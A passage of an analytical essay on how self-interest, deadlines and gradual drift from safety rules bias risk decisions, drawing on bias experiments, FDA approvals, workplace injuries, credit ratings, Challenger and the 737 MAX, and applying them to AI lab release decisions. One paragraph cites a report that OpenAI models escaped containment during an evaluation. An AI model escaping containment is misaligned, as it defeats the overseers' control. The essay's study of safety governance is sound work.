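| tho Pesch and colleagues | 77% | 65% | 23% |

The first two experiments probably make the effect look bigger than it usually is. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 participants, 40% of whom avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Having the option to avoid this information reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

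The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* did not find it in a game about bribes. The paper suggests that people may have less need for an excuse when taking as much as possible isn't clearly wrong.

Researchers disagree more about why people don't look. Vu and colleagues think the evidence fits people who want an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves. To test this, tho Pesch and colleagues also had participants divide money between two charities, so that their own pay wasn't at stake. About as many avoided information in that case (20%) as when their own money was at stake (23%). Even when one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13% didn't look. Some people may dislike weighing one good against another, and others may not be paying attention. Only 21% of the people who avoided information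 when their own money was at stake behaved throughout as if they wanted an excuse.

An AI developer who skips a test may be protecting her bonus, but she may also be tired or dread having to choose between a launch and a warning. Requiring the test would counter all of these motives, while cutting her bonus would counter only the first. Participants in the experiments could also get the information without giving anything up, whereas the team lead's cleaner test would have taken three weeks. The delay gives her a respectable reason not to run it, and makes it harder for anyone to tell whether that was her real reason.

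### Hurry and near misses

A deadline can change behavior even when a person has nothing to gain. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. The experimenters told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, some that the assistant was ready for them, and some that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. Of the students told they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those told the assistant was ready and 10% of those told they were late.

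Roughly half the talks were about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps an injured stranger whom a priest has passed by. Of the students preparing that talk, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those preparing a talk about careers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the study had so few students that it could have missed a real effect. Preparing to speak about the parable didn't reliably make hurried students stop, and on several occasions a student on his way to give that talk stepped over the man.

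In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students agreed that the man might have needed help. Some said they hadn't seen at the time that the situation called for a moral decision. Others seemed anxious and had apparently decided to keep going. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying to help the experimenter, who was relying on them. A developer who has promised colleagues a Thursday launch is in a similar position, and might see a delay as letting them down.

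The 10% figure is one student out of ten, and the 63% is five out of eight. A mistake in assigning students also put too many of them in the middle group. The experiment is good evidence that hurry can matter a lot, but it is too small to show how much. Stopping for a stranger is also a quick decision, whereas a release decision takes days or weeks, which leaves more time to reconsider.

Deadlines usually come with targets, and narrowly missing a target tempts people to exaggerate their results. Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma (2004) had people make words from sets of letters and report their own scores, so they could exaggerate. People who had missed a specific goal exaggerated more than people who had only tried to do their best, whether or not money depended on the goal. The effect was especially strong among people who had narrowly missed their goal.

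These people knew they were misreporting, so they are more like the colleague who deletes the 53% run than the team lead. But the colleague and the team lead are under the same pressure. When a model scores three points over a threshold, everyone who wanted it to score below has narrowly missed that result, and a small correction is enough to bring the score under. Scores just past a threshold therefore probably deserve a second reader, whether or not anybody at the lab is dishonest.

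### Reminders that failed

Research on honesty has had some embarrassing failures. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed an honesty pledge at the top instead of at the bottom. Part of their evidence was the mileage that a car insurer's customers reported. In 2020, the same researchers and two others published larger tests that found no benefit. The next year, other researchers showed that the insurance data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

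Bazerman co-authored both the 2012 paper and the 2020 tests that contradicted it. This doesn't show anything wrong with the experiments on auditors and agents, but it would be good for an unconnected team to repeat them.

A well-known result about moral reminders also failed to replicate. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely (2008) had reported that people cheated less on a paid puzzle task after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. In 2018, 25 laboratories published replications of the experiment, and the reminder did not reduce cheating.

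Both of these failures concern remedies, so they don't undermine the evidence that a stake biases judgment. But they do make it doubtful that a lab could correct the bias by printing its mission statement at the top of the release form. Warnings about bias don't look promising either. When Babcock and Loewenstein told negotiators about self-serving bias, the negotiators expected their opponents to have it but seemed to think they were immune. This suggests that people who disclose a conflict of interest may not then correct for it.

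Having people list the weaknesses of their own side worked much better. Babcock and colleagues asked half of the students in the accident case to do this before making their guesses. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Legal costs roughly halved. Listing specific weaknesses may help because it makes students examine facts they would otherwise discount.

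Before a team lead signs, a lab could ask her to write down the best reasons for thinking the model is above the threshold, which would take an hour. But the evidence for this is one experiment with 49 pairs of students, and someone who writes the same list before every launch may learn to write lists that raise no serious concerns.

### From small stakes to millions

None of these experiments had AI developers judge safety evidence. How well their results apply to developers depends on differences in the size of the bias, the size of the stake and the expertise of the person judging.

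The private valuations in Moore and colleagues' experiments were off by roughly 20% to 30%. In the break-even example, a developer who underestimated the risk by 30% would accept a true risk of up to 0.26% instead of 0.18%, a much smaller change than the threefold underestimate caused. But the people valuing the company had information that limited how far off they could be. Nobody has comparable information about a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and Kunda's account implies that wishes can bias an estimate more when there is less evidence. So a threefold error is possible, though these experiments don't show that it happens.

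Larger stakes could plausibly make the bias worse, but extrapolating from $2 to $2 million is risky. Moore and colleagues suggest that money might distort private beliefs less than loyalty does, because people can tell themselves they took a position for the money and so don't need to believe it. If so, very large shareholdings might lead more developers to knowingly accept a risk and fewer to sincerely misjudge it. Large stakes can also make people more careful if they would lose a lot by being wrong. But the bias persisted in the experiments even though participants were paid for accuracy within the hour, and under launch pressure the reward for approving a model usually comes sooner than any penalty for misjudging it.

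Expertise protects people from this bias less than one might hope. The auditors were professionals, and a team at Carnegie Mellon University found motivated bias among financial planners as well. Babcock and colleagues argue that experience would cure the bias only if people learned that they had it, and that a litigant would have to lose many cases before he blamed his own judgment rather than the judges. An AI developer gets even less feedback about rare disasters, because if she underestimates a one-in-a-thousand risk, her next release will almost certainly go fine anyway.

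The experiments also leave out some safeguards that could protect a real lab. Most participants judged alone, with no colleague who could demand another test and no record that an investigator might read later. Because the researchers often chose ambiguous material, their results apply best to close decisions. Bias is therefore a smaller risk for a lab whose models are all far below its thresholds than for one whose models often land near them.

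The auditor experiment could easily be adapted for AI developers. Researchers could give several hundred of them the same ambiguous test results, tell half that they are responsible for the launch and half that they work for an insurer, and compare how many in each group would release the model. The launches in this test would still be imaginary. To learn what happens when real jobs and money are at stake, researchers need field trials, such as one with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, or the records of industries that have worked under deadlines for decades.

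## Data from industries under deadline and profit pressure

Factories, drug regulators, clinical researchers and credit rating agencies have left records of thousands of decisions made under a deadline or with money at stake. The pressure was not assigned at random, as it would be in an experiment, so every comparison has other possible explanations. But professionals made these decisions over weeks or months, and they could lose their jobs or clients. They also had colleagues, procedures and a fear of blame, which most of the experiments left out.

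### Injuries at firms that barely hit their targets

Stock analysts forecast how much a company will earn, and investors can react badly when it falls even slightly short. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), by accounting professors Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast by a penny. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) tested whether managers who strain to reach the forecast neglect safety. They compared firms that met or just beat the forecast with firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. Earlier research had found that firms that meet or just beat the forecast adjust their finances to reach it more often than firms that beat it easily.

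*Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), an article by Caskey and Ozel that MEC&F Expert Engineers reposted, describes a sample of 35,350 yearly injury records from the workplaces of 868 firms. About one worker in 24 had an injury at firms that just met analysts' earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's trade report *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. For a firm with 10,000 workers, that is about 46 extra injuries a year. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated that the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher at firms that just met forecasts.

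Firms that beat their forecasts comfortably have fewer injuries than firms in the narrow band. This is evidence against the explanation that a surge in orders both raised earnings and tired workers, since the firms that beat their forecasts comfortably should then have the most injuries. The injuries were also associated with higher output per worker and with cuts to discretionary spending, which can include safety training and supervision. Firms in the narrow band may still have harsher managers in general, and would then have more injuries even if no analyst followed them.

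Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that firms followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that the difference is larger among firms with weak internal controls. The two results are compatible, because outside scrutiny can improve a firm's behavior even if the firm behaves worse when it is one cent short of analysts' earnings forecast.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

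A 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. The agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs by a deadline. By 2008, the deadline was ten months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

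FDA drug approvals began to bunch just before the agency's review deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that an urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. They point out that everyone notices a missed deadline at once, and the FDA stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in fees, whereas a bad approval comes to light slowly, if ever.

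Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five "black box" warnings, which the FDA puts on a drug's label for its most serious dangers, but said the agency had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of results. In the original study, 14% of the near-deadline drugs later got a black box warning or left the market, compared with 3% of the others. In the corrected version, the figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

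Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 were miscounted, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. The difference remained when Carpenter and colleagues compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before deadlines existed. They made this comparison because reviewers may spend longer on drugs that worry them, which would make these drugs pile up near the deadline even if nobody rushed.

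Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the link in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say that this study also contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative causes, and that the link is neither robust nor statistically significant once they correct for both. Lanthier and Nardinelli had helped write a critique of the 2008 study, in a dispute that Carpenter and colleagues say involved FDA officials. Both the agency and the researchers who have published the opposite answer have a stake in the question. On this evidence alone, the effect of the FDA's deadlines is plausible but unsettled.

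In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) avoid this dispute by comparing drugs approved at different times of year. They collected more than 8,000 approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Nearly 19% came in December, more than twice the average for other months, though the researchers know of no agency that formally judges reviewers on how much they finish by the end of the year. Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The increase was larger in years when an unusually high share of approvals came in December.

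Cohen and colleagues tested several explanations other than haste:

| Possible explanation | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies leave the hardest drugs until December | Whether December drugs were chemically newer or worked in a new way | No difference |
| Companies time risky applications for a busy month | US drugs whose review was due to end in December | No more reports than for other drugs |
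| More people take December drugs | Adjusted for the size of the US market | The increase remained |
| Something else changes in late November | Approvals in the week before Thanksgiving, in the US and the EU | More reports in the US only |

The Thanksgiving comparison is the most convincing of these, because it's hard to think of anything about the drugs themselves that would follow an American holiday. However, with the strictest controls, the December increase in the US is only borderline significant, although the European one is clearer. Reports of adverse effects are also a rough measure, since doctors and patients fail to report many cases and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm.

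From these reports, Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year. They start with 77 December drugs a year in the US and EU and about 1,200 reports for an ordinary drug. A 20% increase in reports for those 77 drugs adds about 18,500, and 7.6% of US reports involve a death. The estimate assumes that the drug caused every reported death. It also ignores patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, whom the data can't identify, so faster reviews might have prevented more deaths than they caused.

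The reviewers owned no shares in the drug companies. They could have met their deadlines by rejecting applications, but approvals are easy to count, and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevents, just as nobody sees the benefit of the team lead's three-week delay. Haste can do harm even when a drug should be approved, because reviewers also choose doses and warnings, and Carpenter and colleagues suspect that these get too little attention as the deadline approaches. At an AI lab, the corresponding late decisions are about which safeguards to add to a model.

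### When the maker pays for the trial

Drug companies fund many of the trials that test their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers on whether this funding affects what trials report. Together the papers compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies with industry funding were 27% more likely than others to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

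The review contains little evidence on whether sponsors understate harm, which would be the closest parallel to a safety evaluation. Only four papers covered it, and their combined estimate is compatible with anything from about a third fewer favorable findings to almost three times as many.

Standard checks of method did not expose the bias. Company-funded studies assigned patients to treatments about as soundly as other studies, and did better at hiding who was getting which treatment. But their results might be more favorable because companies test better drugs, or test them against weaker rivals. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, shows that companies do both, and removes these effects by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did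 better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three with other funding.

Across 509 published trials of psychiatric drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its maker had funded the trial or had ties to its authors. Trials with different funders were similar in length, dosage and patients. Most of the gap disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials, because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published.

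Every trial can be sound and the published record still badly biased, because someone chose which results to publish. An AI lab would create the same problem if it ran ten safety evaluations and described only the seven reassuring ones. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered in advance, and Oostrom finds a smaller sponsorship effect both after that change and among registered trials. Other changes in the same years may explain part of the decline.

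Industry-funded trials still tend to favor the sponsor, despite trial registration. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* finds that 92% of trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor, compared with 80% of trials funded by industry and other sources. The comparison doesn't control for the drug being tested, so companies may just have fully funded the trials they expected to succeed.

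### Better grades for better clients

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for these ratings until the 1970s. Now the seller of the debt pays, typically only if the agency publishes the rating. In 2007 and 2008 the agencies downgraded thousands of securities made from bundled mortgages and other loans, some by ten steps.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested whether credit rating agencies gave better ratings to the issuers that paid them most. They could test this because some issuers gave one agency far more business than another. They studied 672 structured debt deals from 1999 to 2011, most of them European, and converted each deal's ratings into the extra interest that investors usually demand for debt with those ratings. After adjusting for late payments on the underlying loans, cash reserves, insurance and the identity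 of the issuer, a one standard deviation increase in shared business was associated with ratings that implied 41% less extra interest, measured against the average deal. All three big agencies favored their larger clients, especially for complicated deals and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006.

The main rival explanation is ratings shopping, which *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes. An issuer asks several agencies for a rating and hires the most generous one, so published ratings come out too high even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of their ratings will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too generous. Shopping could even produce a link between high ratings and shared business, if issuers keep returning to an agency that honestly thinks well of their deals. Complicated deals leave more room for both honest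 error and favors, so the result for those deals fits either explanation.

Evidence from India is consistent with Efing and Hau's. In 2010, Indian regulators began requiring rating agencies to disclose what other business they did with the companies they rated. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* reports that the economists Baghai and Becker used these disclosures to compare several ratings of the same debt. Agencies that also sold the issuer other services rated the debt 0.3 notches higher (a notch is one step on the rating scale), a gap that differences in the debt itself can't explain.

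Some of the generosity in credit ratings before the crisis seems to have come from judgment calls. Efing and Hau cite Griffin and Tang, who found that rating agencies adjusted the output of their computer models by hand, which led to worse downgrades later. The adjustments were larger when competition was stronger. OpenAI's framework leaves similar room for judgment about test results, and the ratings data are a reason to record which way such adjustments go.

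Efing and Hau mention a comparison in which a rating agency paid by its subscribers was faster and more accurate than Moody's. But investors who pay for ratings have their own preferences, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that these can bias ratings too, unless the company's other investors scrutinize them.

### Why the motives stay hidden

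These records can't show what anyone was thinking. A factory's injury rate might rise because a manager knowingly cut safety training, because he had persuaded himself that the training was useless, or because he never thought about it. Caskey and Ozel lean toward the last explanation. They found a weaker link between forecasts and injuries in three settings: industries with strong unions, states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and firms that could lose government contracts over a poor safety record. They think managers in these settings find injuries harder to overlook. But a manager who deliberately weighed injuries against profit would also take more care where injuries cost more, as the break-even formula predicts.

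Comparisons can sometimes rule out a motive. A formal year-end quota can't explain the December surge in drug approvals, because the reviewers didn't have one. Internal documents occasionally provide further evidence. The US Justice Department's case against the rating agency S&P cites a 2004 memo that gave commercial staff who managed client relationships a role in discussing rating criteria, but the memo doesn't show what an analyst believed when she signed a rating.

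Other methods fill some of the gap. A field trial can show what caused a bias by varying incentives at random, as one did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, but it can't show whether anyone was aware of the bias. Accident investigators can read emails and question the people involved, as they did after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but only a few cases go badly enough to be investigated. Journals may also prefer studies that find an effect of pressure, which would make the published estimates too high, much as selective publication does for drug trials.

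### Too few accidents to count

Researchers can't simply repeat these studies on frontier AI labs. The studies needed hundreds or thousands of similar decisions, a way to tell which ones people made under pressure, and a count of harm collected by someone other than the decision-maker. The labs make far fewer major releases, and nobody has a consistent count of serious AI accidents.

The rarer the harm, the more releases researchers would need to detect the effect of haste. Suppose haste triples the chance that a release causes a serious problem, from 5% to 15%, as in the corrected drug data. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 140 hurried releases and 140 unhurried ones. If haste instead tripled the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.3%, they would need nearly 8,000 of each, which would take too long to collect.

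AI also has no agreed unit of harm. US employers record injuries under common federal definitions, and a report to the FDA names the drug that is the "primary suspect". But after a cyberattack, investigators may not know whether the attacker used an AI model, which one he used, or whether he could have managed without it. A count that included every false answer would rank labs differently from one that included only break-ins. Labs may also hurry most over their most capable models, because those are the ones rivals are about to match. A simple comparison of labs would then not separate the danger of haste from the danger of the model.

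Corrections after release would be easier to count than disasters. Carpenter and colleagues treated new warnings on drug labels as signs of problems that a slower review might have caught. Labs could log each safeguard they tighten after a launch, along with the planned and actual launch dates, and researchers could then check whether models that launched under pressure needed more fixes. But a lab that searched hard for its own mistakes would log more of them, so the most careful lab could have the worst record unless outsiders did some of the searching.

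## Accident investigations and the slow drift from safety rules

AI has had too few accidents to study statistically, but in other industries investigators have followed the decisions behind single disasters year by year. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the cause to a booster rocket joint that had worried some engineers since 1977. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from this case.

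### How damage became acceptable

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning gas inside. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to reach the rings. By the original design standards, any burn on a ring meant the joint wasn't working properly.

In a 1977 test, a joint in the space shuttle's booster rocket opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". He then wrote two more warnings, which his branch chief signed. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found no reply to either. The shuttle started flying in 1981.

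| Date | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A burn 0.053 inches deep on a primary ring | The top-level review before the next flight didn't mention it |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint opened | NASA stopped counting it as a backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Burns on primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that burns couldn't exceed 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
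| January 1985 | Hot gas got past primary rings on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring burned 0.171 inches deep and never sealed, and its backup burned too | Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

Each decision had a technical argument behind it. After the April 1985 flight, engineers concluded that a leak check at too low a pressure had missed the faulty seal, so they raised the pressure. But the check blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas through to the rings. As the check pressure on the nozzle joints went up in two steps, the share of flights with damage to those joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. People at Thiokol and NASA knew of this connection and accepted more burns in exchange for a more reliable check.

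The damage was also irregular enough to explain away. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) points out that most early flights had no booster problems. When one appeared, engineers found a local cause and fixed it, and the next flights looked fine. Damage on every flight from a single obvious cause would have been much harder to accept.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. Challenger's last launch came after 24 successful shuttle flights. That record was good evidence against a failure rate above about 12% per flight, but it was too short to distinguish a 2% risk from one in 100,000. It was even weaker evidence about the risk of launching in conditions that nobody had tried.

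### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. Cold rubber is stiff, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said that sealing the joint with it would be like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch.

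Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. A senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol reversed its recommendation. Lund told the Presidential Commission that his company had always had to show it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

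Nobody could prove that. The rings had usually held, so the engineers could argue only that the odds were getting worse, and Boisjoly had no figures for how much. The managers looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damage and saw no pattern. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, three had damaged rings, compared with all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, a split that extreme would have occurred by chance about once in 300 times. Two investigators who weren't engineers made this comparison after the accident.

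Testers at an AI lab are in a similar position when they suspect a model is dangerous but can't show it, unless the lab applies a "cannot rule out" standard, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### Mistake or calculation?

After going through NASA's records, in an archive of more than 200,000 documents, Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. The managers had followed NASA's procedures, and this reassured them that their assessment of the risk was right. She had at first suspected, as people tend to after a disaster like this, that the managers were what sociologists call amoral calculators, who weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the likely penalty and break it if the gain is greater. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution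 to the wind".

NASA had won funding for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves. In Vaughan's account, the resulting concern about cost and schedule shaped what seemed reasonable to both engineers and managers before they consciously weighed anything.

The break-even formula is also evidence against deliberate calculation. A disaster would hurt a manager's career far more than a delay, so even a completely selfish manager would have launched only if he thought the risk of the cold destroying the shuttle was small.

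The Commission was harsher. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says it concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan also writes that nobody broke a rule in the launch decisions about the boosters, but the Commission found that NASA's rules required Marshall to report the 1985 launch constraint to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of it. I think this finding weakens Vaughan's claim about the rules more than her claim about motives, because people also break reporting rules through carelessness or confusion.

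Some critics worry that Vaughan's explanation excuses the people involved. Allinson reviewed her book in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, whose subtitle refers to "the banality and the inevitability of evil". Vaughan does think that people should answer for the harm they cause, but she argues that punishing a manager changes little if his successor faces the same schedule and incomplete reports.

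Vaughan also accepts that amoral calculation happens. Before Ford sold a flawed version of its Pinto car, staff compared the cost of a safer design with the cost of the expected deaths, at $200,000 each. But such cases may be less common than their fame suggests. Vaughan cites a review that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies. Companies might do such weighing more often, because they have profits to protect.

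### Boeing and the inspectors on its payroll

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to competition with Airbus, which had announced a new version of its A320. Boeing responded by putting larger engines on the 737, a model from the 1960s, because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. This choice also let airlines avoid costly simulator training for pilots.

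The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing first meant MCAS to act only in rare, steep climbs, but later gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Staff judged each change acceptable. On both flights, MCAS responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the pilots couldn't stop it.

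The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the safety analysis of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives. Delegation makes sense because a manufacturer's engineers know the plane best, but their employer gains when they approve it. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had also overruled concerns raised by the agency's own engineers. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, treats two crashes of a compliant plane as proof that the rules were inadequate.

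Honest drift explains only part of what happened at Boeing. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" and production pressures among the main factors the committee identified. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, also reports that investigators found deception by the company. Anyone who knowingly misled the regulator is like the colleague who deletes the 53% run, not the team lead. But the committee also found that the plane's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it, so he can't have knowingly accepted a danger he hadn't understood.

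### Four mechanisms at AI labs

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such drift and argue that all of them operate at frontier labs. One is production pressure. As labs compete with each other and the United States competes with China, the burden of proof shifts to people who urge caution, as it did to Thiokol's engineers. For this claim, the paper cites sources such as the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, both of which predate OpenAI. These sources can explain why labs might shift the burden but can't establish that they did.

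AI developers draw false assurance from past success, much as NASA did from its safe shuttle flights. They treat good benchmark results as evidence of safety, and if a released model then causes no visible harm, people trust both the model and the tests more. Each such release makes stricter standards harder to argue for. Past success is even weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for the shuttle, because the next model is usually more capable than the ones that caused no trouble. The paper's most concrete evidence is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped containment during an evaluation. This is good evidence that safeguards can fail, but weaker evidence that earlier successes had made anyone complacent.

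Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way an organization's structure keeps information from people who need it, even when no one is hiding it. Barkett and colleagues illustrate it with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and confusing instruments kept operators from working out what was happening. At AI labs, safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives, and testers may document a problem but lack the power to delay a release. Barkett and colleagues also cite safety researchers who resigned because they thought their companies put products first. Those resignations are weak evidence for structural secrecy, because a researcher can tell her leaders everything she knows and still be overruled.

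The fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, applies only partly to AI. Labs write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies, and the expertise to check them accumulates inside the labs, which resembles the FAA's reliance on Boeing. But AI never had strong outside oversight to erode. Anthropic's external reviews and OpenAI's embedded assessors have added some, though these arrangements still depend on the labs' cooperation.

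### How often does drift end in disaster?

Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters with unusually complete records, and say that these cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 dangerous projects end in disaster, and all 10 had drifted from their safety rules. If only 20 projects drifted, half of those failed, but if 800 drifted, 1.25% failed. Three case studies of disasters fit both possibilities equally well. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in five industries. This makes it more likely that drift is common, but if it is, most of it may do no harm.

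Barkett and colleagues also concede that their evidence could reflect honest learning, since a lab might relax a rule because it has learned that the rule was pointless. They suggest checking whether policy revisions follow new safety findings or rivals' moves. But NASA's engineers also thought they were learning when they ran tests, calculated limits and updated them.

One exchange at the Commission's hearings points to a way to tell the difference. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the 0.171-inch burn had shown the analysis of one type of joint to be wrong, which should have cast doubt on the similar analysis of the other type. Mulloy responded by explaining that particular burn. People who are learning should trust a method less after its prediction fails badly. A lab could apply this test by recording, before release, what it expects from a model, then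 checking whether a surprise led it to re-examine its evaluations or only to explain the surprise.

AI labs are also much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were. They employ safety teams, and their staff publish research on how evaluations fail. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness won't prevent drift if the organization stays the same, and admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. The experiments on self-serving bias, in which warnings failed, give their reply some support.

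### Organizations that rarely fail

Other researchers studied organizations that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents, which became known as high-reliability organizations. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began examining air traffic control, a nuclear power company and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described habits that such organizations share. Staff treat small errors as signs of larger problems, distrust simple explanations, and let the person who knows most make an urgent decision, regardless of rank.

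In an often-told example, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the sailor received a formal commendation for reporting his own mistake. In this case, reporting it helped both his career and the safety of the ship.

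This research has the same selection problem in reverse, because it chose organizations for their success. A good record can also be partly luck. US nuclear weapons had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but when the political scientist Scott Sagan studied their history in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he found a worrying number of close calls. In mid-January 1986, NASA might well have looked like a high-reliability organization too. It had completed 24 safe shuttle flights and had reviewers whose job was to attack the engineers' analysis.

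Caution is also easier for carriers than for AI labs. Crews repeat the same operations thousands of times, so they quickly learn what goes wrong, and they can stop landing planes for an afternoon without losing customers to a competitor. Rewarding people who report problems is the habit most likely to transfer to AI labs, since it doesn't depend on a stable technology.

### What remains without self-interest

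Each of the four mechanisms would survive to some extent in an organization whose staff had nothing personal to gain.

| Mechanism | What self-interest adds | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Pay, promotion or prestige for launching on time | Tight budgets, and promises to colleagues and customers |
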